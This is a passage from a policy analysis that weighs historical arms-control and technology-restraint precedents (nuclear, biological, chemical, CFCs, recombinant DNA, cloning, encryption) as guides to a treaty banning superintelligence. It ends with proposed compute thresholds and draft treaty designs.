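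Two of the RAND critics, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead, so that neither side feels it has to strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Neither approach does much for someone who mainly worries about an uncontrollable system, because a country cannot recover if such a system kills its whole population.

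MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can observe a chip factory far more easily than the automation of a research team, and they would have years to respond. But a chip factory is further removed from an armed attack than anything Israel or the United States has bombed, so the earlier line would be harder to defend in law.

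## What weapons bans achieved: nuclear, biological and chemical

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, governments first tried to ban a new technology by controlling its supply chain. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, worked out how every country could renounce nuclear weapons. The committee saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection and similar policing, according to its report, quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have had to judge each country's intentions.

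The committee proposed that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the industry. The authority's powers would have included owning every uranium and thorium mine in the world, overseeing nuclear research and licensing peaceful uses (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The committee chose to control uranium because geologists thought the ore was rare and nobody could keep the physics secret for long.

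Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would also keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls afterwards. Neither side changed its position. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

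The Baruch Plan was proposed in time, when only one country had nuclear weapons and the second was three years from getting them. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other. The plan also wrongly treated uranium mining as the bottleneck in making bombs. By the 1950s, prospectors had found so much uranium that owning the mines no longer looked workable, and later agreements concentrated on the plants that turn ore into bomb material.

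### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries American reactor technology if they promised not to build nuclear weapons. His programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The programme also brought some countries closer to building nuclear weapons. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among those that turned civilian assistance into weapons programmes.

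Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968. The treaty lets those five keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament, and the other members may have civilian nuclear power in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons.

Inspectors can police the treaty because bombs need fissile material, which is hard to make. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and bombs usually need about 90, so a bomb-maker needs a large enrichment plant, such as one with thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which requires a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel.

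Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the operator's accounts, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They check whether a "significant quantity" is missing, which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

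Most of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium is outside these inspections, mainly because it belongs to nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), puts the world's stock at 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. Only about 10 tonnes of the uranium and 160 tonnes of the plutonium are under safeguards or monitoring. That 160 tonnes of plutonium is 20,000 significant quantities. If inspectors relied on measurement alone, a 1 percent error could hide enough for 200 bombs, so they also need the seals and cameras.

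In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There were four at the time. SIPRI counted nine in January 2026, with about 12,187 warheads between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. The ninth, North Korea, is the only country to have joined without nuclear weapons and then built them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

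The treaty explains only part of the gap between Kennedy's warning and the number of nuclear-armed states today. His warning was a guess, and nobody can know how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty. West Germany and Japan also had American protection, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. But the treaty gave governments a way to reassure their neighbours, and inspections made a secret programme riskier.

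Some members still cheated. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme during the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and outsiders learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, but each country decides whether to accept it.

The inspectors in North Korea detected the problem. Samples they took in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. After eleven years of threats and bargaining, it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. SIPRI now estimates that it has about 60 warheads. Other governments had known about the problem for more than a decade before the test but had not been willing or able to stop it.

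Military force can also damage the inspection system. SIPRI judges that the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites undermined their declared goal of non-proliferation because they led to the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring there.

### New START and what followed

The NPT did not cap the largest arsenals, and Washington and Moscow limited those in separate treaties. The last, New START, was signed in 2010 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections to check the numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

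Both governments said they continued to respect the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). SIPRI estimates that the United States has 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia has 1,796. These figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they are not evidence of cheating, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China, which has about 620 warheads, refused, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks quickly. Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

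On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation but gave no date for it and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the American and Russian arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century.

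The world still has far fewer nuclear warheads than at its Cold War peak of well over 50,000. SIPRI attributes the continuing decline entirely to the dismantling of retired American and Russian weapons. Stockpiles available for military use are growing, and rose by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

For an AI agreement, the end of New START is a more worrying precedent than North Korea's withdrawal. The Americans abandoned the limits partly because they thought Russia was cheating, but they also objected to a treaty between two countries while a third was catching up. An AI agreement between the United States and China could meet the same objection if another country came close to the frontier.

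### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further than the NPT, which lets some members keep nuclear weapons. It forbids all members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. However, the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

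The Biological Weapons Convention had no equivalent of enriched uranium to control. A few bacteria can multiply into tonnes in the fermenters that vaccine makers use, and research on defending against a disease, which the treaty permits, looks much like research on spreading it. President Nixon had already renounced US biological weapons in 1969, after advisers told him they added little to a nuclear arsenal.

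The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including smallpox, plague and anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

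Western governments suspected that the programme existed but could not prove it. Their best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, by which time it had run for about 17 years under a treaty that prohibited it.

Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biotechnology companies' secrets. The argument continues, and SIPRI reports that procedural deadlock prevented the convention's members from agreeing on substantive measures in 2025.

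The convention has 190 members, and no government today admits to having biological weapons, but it is hard to say what the convention prevented. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and can infect the attacker's own troops, so many armies may have lost little by giving them up. Critics of an AI ban can fairly cite Biopreparat as proof that a great power will sign a prohibition and break it on an industrial scale. Biopreparat is weaker evidence against a ban with inspections, because the Soviet Union did not face any.

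### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, but governments could still make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, banned possession as well. It has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Chemicals posed the same problem as germs, since many of the ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds an amount that fits that use.

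The treaty uses three lists of chemicals to guide inspections. The strictest list covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of these agents in total, for purposes such as research and medicine. Members must declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities, and the OPCW inspects a selection of these plants. A member may also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

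Eight members declared stockpiles, totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Workers burned or neutralised them while OPCW inspectors were present. The original deadline was 2007, but the work was dangerous and expensive, and the last of the eight, the United States, finished only in July 2023. Despite the delay, this is the best example of governments getting rid of a weapon that already existed in large quantities.

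The inspectors could count only what governments declared, and Syria did not declare everything. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. SIPRI notes that the programme was thought to have been eliminated by 2016. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Some of those weapons were cylinders of chlorine, which no country can ban outright because waterworks need it.

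Other governments did little to stop this. Russia used its veto to end a UN investigation into who was responsible, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021. In 2025, the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's promised to help destroy any remaining chemical weapons. OPCW teams have also confirmed that a riot-control agent was present on battlefields in Ukraine. The convention forbids using such agents as a method of warfare, and several states have asked Russia to explain.

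### How long bans last under threat

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibit weapons that go on killing civilians after a war. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined either treaty.

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania left the cluster-munitions treaty, becoming the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian arms-control agreement. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty on 27 December, followed in 2026 by Poland on 10 January and Finland, a member for about fourteen years, on 20 February. All five border Russia and cited the danger it posed after its invasion of Ukraine.

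The mine treaty has roughly 165 members, but these five are among those with the strongest military reason to want mines. Membership by 160 countries that have no use for a weapon is weak evidence that a ban would last among countries that do.

None of the five has left the NPT or the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Mines help a small army defend a long border against a larger force, and Finland's border with Russia is over 1,300 kilometres long. Sarin would be much less useful to Finland and would damage its reputation far more. A ban on advanced AI would be closer to the mine treaty, because many governments expect AI to be useful for defence and would hesitate to give it up while a hostile neighbour kept it.

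### Were these treaties too late?

All three of the main weapons treaties came long after the weapons they covered.

| Treaty | First use in war | Opened for signature | Who had the weapon by then | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 | 1968 | Five states openly, and probably Israel | Nine states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | First World War | 1972 | The Soviet Union; the United States had just given it up | No state admits to having it |
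| Chemical Weapons Convention | First World War | 1993 | At least the eight members that later declared stocks | No declared stocks remain |

The Baruch Plan failed even though it was proposed before nuclear weapons had spread, while the Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded long after chemical weapons had. By 1993 chemical weapons were nearly eighty years old and libraries held instructions for making them, yet governments agreed to destroy their stocks because the Cold War was over and their generals no longer valued them. This is good evidence against the general claim that governments cannot ban something that already exists. Waiting can still do harm, however, as the delay between Hiroshima and the NPT gave four more countries time to test a bomb.

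The nuclear case is also some evidence that a ban can work after know-how has spread. Physicists in dozens of countries understand how a simple atomic bomb works. Summerscales points out that every non-proliferation scheme since the Baruch Plan has restricted materials more than information. Countries that lacked the material could not build a bomb, however much their scientists knew. The same approach could work for AI models that nobody has trained yet, for as long as training them requires thousands of specialised chips.

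A recall would not work for models that are already public. The recall of chemical weapons succeeded because burning mustard gas destroys it and inspectors can watch. Released weights are more like germs, since anyone with a sample can make more. The Biological Weapons Convention survives mainly because governments have chosen not to use biological weapons, and a government that changed its mind would face few physical obstacles.

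A larger difficulty with using these treaties as precedents is that, under them, no leading power stopped developing something it believed would decide its rivalry with another. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to do that. The NPT required little of the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons that its advisers thought nearly useless, and under New START each side kept enough warheads to destroy the other. South Africa did surrender a working arsenal, but by then the Cold War had ended and Cuban troops were leaving Angola.

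### Civilian buyers

The strongest objection to comparing AI with weapons is that weapons have few civilian buyers and AI has many. When governments banned nerve gas, no hospital or software company lost a product it relied on, and few voters noticed. A ban on advanced AI would hurt companies, their investors and millions of customers who expect each model to be better than the last. The failure to agree on biological weapons inspections in 2001 suggests how much commercial interests matter. The United States rejected the inspections partly because inspectors might see American biotechnology companies' trade secrets, even though the companies would have kept all their products.

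Supporters of a ban can reply that nuclear and chemical technology also have many civilian buyers. About thirty countries generate electricity from nuclear reactors, and SIPRI notes that every country with a civilian nuclear industry can produce fissile material. The chemical industry is even larger. The treaties permit these industries and restrict particular materials or activities within them. Scher and colleagues take the same approach in proposing an agreement that would prohibit large training runs and some research but let people keep using today's AI. They accept that this would still mean forgoing useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

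This reply is only partly convincing. A power company has no use for uranium enriched to 90 percent, so a rule against it does not affect the company's customers. But AI companies sell capability, and a limit on capability takes away the product their customers would have bought next. Advocates of a ban answer that nobody would want to buy a system its makers cannot control, which is persuasive only to people who already believe the next systems might be uncontrollable.

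Governments have accepted burdensome limits before when they were frightened enough. Finke suggests that the NPT's members agreed to unprecedented inspections because they believed nuclear war was a real possibility, and he cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of causing one. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI agreement would take the danger just as seriously. But the governments that negotiated the NPT in the 1960s had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no comparable AI disaster has happened.

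## What happened when civilian technologies and software were restrained

In two respects, the 1987 treaty limiting ozone-destroying chemicals is a closer precedent for AI than any weapons ban. Governments agreed to it although ozone loss had caused no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, and the companies that made the chemicals had millions of ordinary customers. Governments and scientists have also tried to restrain gene splicing, human cloning, gene editing and encryption software, with very different results.

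### The ozone treaty

For decades manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before researchers published the measurements that tied the loss to CFCs.

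At first the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade. As the evidence and the alternatives improved, its members agreed to end production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

Substitutes made restricting CFCs much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. Many users switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes as safer. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. Customers hardly noticed either change because their refrigerators still kept food cold.

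The treaty also made it expensive to stay outside. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, so a country could not refuse to join and then profit by supplying them. Members later stopped selling CFCs to non-members too. China and India still held back because they expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators, which used CFCs. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually joined.

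Supporters of a superintelligence treaty often cite this precedent, as in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. A treaty could copy the trade measures by denying chips to non-members, and the payments by sharing the benefits of permitted AI. Substitutes for advanced AI would be harder to provide. The MAGIC proposal would leave narrow systems alone, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, and these could meet some of the demand for advanced AI. But a system that could meet all of it would itself be advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which favours a halt, concedes that earlier cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits.

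### The CFC-11 violation

Anyone with the right instruments can check compliance with the ozone treaty by sampling the air. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the concentration of CFC-11, a banned gas, slowed from 2.1 parts per trillion a year in 2002–2012 to 1.0 in 2015–2017. Countries had reported almost no production of the gas since 2006, so the decline should have sped up as old foam leaked the last of it.

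The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by half, which suggested a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases blown in from eastern Asia. Montzka and his colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 percent, though changes in the stratosphere might account for as much as half of that. Leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain the rise, because the leakage rate would have had to double in fifteen years. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

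Campaigners went to China soon afterwards and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced the emissions more precisely, using weather models and readings from stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island. Eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013. That was 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, possibly more. The monitoring network had too many gaps to locate the rest.

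The Conversation (2019) reported that Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. So a treaty that every country had joined was violated for about five years before anyone published the evidence. The treaty still achieved most of its aim, since emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and were about 67,000 tonnes a year even during the violation.

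An AI ban might fail if violations occurred on that scale. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Training a model also releases no gas that a neighbouring country could measure.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to suspend certain experiments. University and industrial laboratories everywhere complied, according to the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024).

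About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let research resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. Scher and colleagues note that the resulting guidelines prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health made its version a condition of research grants in 1976 and relaxed it over the following years, when the feared accidents did not happen.

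The pause lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell yet. Vermeer also stresses that the researchers broadly agreed on the risks, whereas AI researchers do not. He concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed unless AI researchers reach similar agreement or an incident makes the danger obvious to the public.

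Since he wrote that, more than a thousand AI developers have signed "Pacing the Frontier", which brings them somewhat closer to the biologists' position. But they asked their government to prepare the means for a later slowdown, whereas Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments.

The agreement scientists reached at Asilomar did not bind military programmes. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons network that later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

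### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning human beings. Almost every government opposed creating cloned babies, but they disagreed about research. The United States and many Catholic countries wanted to prohibit all human cloning, while Britain and others permitted the cloning of embryos for medical research. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and governments later gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit human cloning, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain said the declaration would not change its policy.

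Governments agreed on the central prohibition but failed to get a treaty because they tried to settle a wider question at the same time. AI negotiators could make the same mistake if they tried to settle disputes over surveillance or jobs in the same treaty as a ban on superintelligence.

National laws filled some of the gap. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites the declaration as a precedent for AI. PauseAI has also claimed that more than 60 countries banned human cloning fully or partly, and that these bans were enough to prevent any verified case. The laws are probably only part of the reason. The United States has no federal ban on reproductive cloning, and no verified case has occurred there either. The Dolly team needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb, and few people want a cloned child enough to accept such odds.

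Gene editing is easier. By 2013 biologists had CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for changing DNA. In 2015 prominent scientists called for a moratorium on making heritable changes to human embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later criminalized implanting edited embryos.

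Vermeer treats the case as a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. The public learned of it only when a journalist found the trial's registration and He Jiankui announced the births. Some scientists again called for a global moratorium, but others opposed one. The US National Academies and the World Health Organization did not firmly recommend a moratorium and instead proposed conditions for clinical trials.

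He Jiankui's violation harmed three children at most, and nobody could copy his result by downloading it. A developer who broke an AI ban could publish the model's weights the same day for others to download.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption is the critics' closest analogy, because the American government was trying to control a file. Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Vermeer reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding of the research and warned the organisers of a symposium that they might violate arms-export law.

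For the next two decades the United States classified encryption software as a munition. In the 1990s companies could generally export it only if the key was short, often 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and weak encryption for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying values on about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values, too many for anyone to search through.

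The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

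Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government had already loosened its rules that January, letting companies export most consumer encryption after a review and letting programmers publish source code online if they notified the authorities.

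Sources disagree about how badly the controls failed. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say they failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Vermeer thinks the controls probably did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, the people the NSA worried about most, obtained it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and the weak export versions left security holes that engineers were still finding decades later.

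### Where the analogy fits AI

The comparison fits the published weights of AI models well, because nobody can take those back either. Vermeer warns governments against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or weights. The free-speech argument applies less well to weights. The judges in Bernstein relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and nobody can read a list of 100 billion weights.

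The analogy with PGP, which no official in the 1990s could have switched off, is weaker for models that stay on a company's servers, such as the two that Anthropic suspended in June 2026. The export order required a licence only for foreign users, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but the company could not quickly tell them from Americans, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order was crude and cut off businesses in allied countries without warning, but it stopped the use of the models.

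The comparison with encryption does not hold for training leading AI models. A programmer in 1991 could write and run strong encryption on an ordinary personal computer, but training a leading model now takes thousands of specialised chips. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that governments might control AI much as they had controlled cryptography, partly because both ran on general-purpose hardware, which was a reasonable view at the time. Some opponents of restrictions on open weights also favour safeguards based on hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting weights pushes users towards unsupervised channels, and proposes building safeguards into the hardware instead. If people could one day train dangerous models on ordinary computers, the encryption analogy would apply to training too.

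### Which features went with success

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that states or companies delayed or abandoned. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they forget weapons and machines that nobody built.

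Maas's examples are less encouraging than their number suggests, because many projects ended over cost or bureaucratic quarrels and only a few because of treaties, public opinion or real concern about risk. In his account, restraint seems to have been easier when a technology took a long time to develop with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

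Public dislike may be growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an American survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. Local opposition has stopped a valuable technology before. AI Impacts found that protests and accidents led some countries to ban nuclear reactors and others to regulate them so heavily that few companies built any. With fewer new reactors, companies also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

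AI Impacts studied two other technologies that people held back despite their apparent value: reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. In both cases, social norms mattered as much as written rules. But the researchers doubt that people resisted much temptation in these cases, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the money their models earn.

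The table compares the four cases on features that might explain their results, and adds the training of advanced AI.

| Case | Few producers | Good substitutes | Visible violations | Weak military demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Production almost ended |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No, but the pause was short | Partly | No | Pause held, then rules |
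| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | No | Partly, such as embryo screening | Partly | Yes | No treaty; three known edited children and no verified clone |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | Controls mostly withdrawn |
| Training advanced AI | Yes, for now | Partly | Disputed | No | Undecided |

CFCs had all four features and encryption had none, so comparing them cannot show which feature mattered most. The DNA pause suggests that a short, voluntary halt in civilian laboratories can succeed despite strong military interest, but it is weak evidence on whether a long ban on something armies want would work.

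Lists of this kind also suffer from selection bias. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes only technologies that somebody held back from, and it names CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that its researchers have not investigated. Such a list can't show how often restraint fails, or whether the failures had the same features as the successes. Encryption is the only clear failure among the four cases here, and choosing cases such as alcohol prohibition or music piracy instead would make restraint look much less promising. Anyone who scores these cases also knows how they ended, which makes it easy to find features that fit the outcomes.

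## Where a ban would draw the line

A ban on developing superintelligence has to prohibit something that an inspector can recognise before the system exists. The Montreal Protocol lists the chemicals it restricts by formula, so a laboratory can test whether a cylinder holds CFC-11, but superintelligence has no formula and there is no sample to test. Drafters have tried describing what the forbidden system could do, limiting the computation used to train any model, and restricting research that would make training more efficient.

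### Defining the forbidden system

Miotti's 2023 draft bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name. It defines human-level AI as matching people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and superintelligence as exceeding them "in most or all domains". Definitions like these cover the systems people fear regardless of how they are built, and in principle they place no burden on users of narrower tools.

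A developer cannot apply limits on capabilities before training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than computation, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A regulator could test the finished model, but by then the weights would exist and someone might have copied them.

The wording is also open to dispute. Today's chatbots write software, translate and pass professional exams, so a judge could decide that they already count as human-level AI and are illegal. The maker of a much stronger system could argue that it is not human-level because it still fails at things most people find easy.

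Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is narrower, but nobody could safely run a conclusive test of whether a system meets it. Their draft therefore creates a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended. The definition states the treaty's purpose, but inspectors would apply only the numerical limits.

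Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, has since proposed a wider category in *The Closing Window* (2026). Governments would be able to stop any system that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build such a system, or be modified to do either. This would cover the steps on the way to superintelligence, but it requires even more foresight, because a regulator would have to guess what other people might do to a model after its release.

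### Counting computation

A developer has to plan the size of a training run before renting or buying the chips, so a regulator can ask for the figure in advance. Both drafts prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, a company under that limit could train a model with 100 billion weights on at most about 1.6 trillion tokens.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because developers will be getting more out of the same compute by the time a treaty takes effect. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United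 States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

Compute is only a rough guide to capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the progress at the frontier to growth in training compute, which supports basing a limit on compute. But it finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. A more efficient company could therefore stay under the limit while training a model that a less efficient company would have to exceed the limit to match.

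A limit on training compute also misses improvements that don't depend on more training compute. For example, reasoning models solve harder problems when they run for longer, and that computation happens after training. The limit would also restrict some large but harmless models, so the Scher draft allows exemptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

The two drafts differ most over models that already exist. Miotti's would prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, some with open weights. Under Miotti's text, a student with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would be breaking the law, and the treaty would require a recall that no government could complete. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and would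 prohibit only further training above 10²³ FLOP.

### The Scher draft

The draft that Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is the most complete plan for a ban so far. The United States and China would form its executive council, which could act only when both agreed. Either country could veto decisions by the technical agency under the council, and the two could admit other countries to the council later. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the same compute limits, but its fifteen-member council would make the decisions, usually by majority vote.

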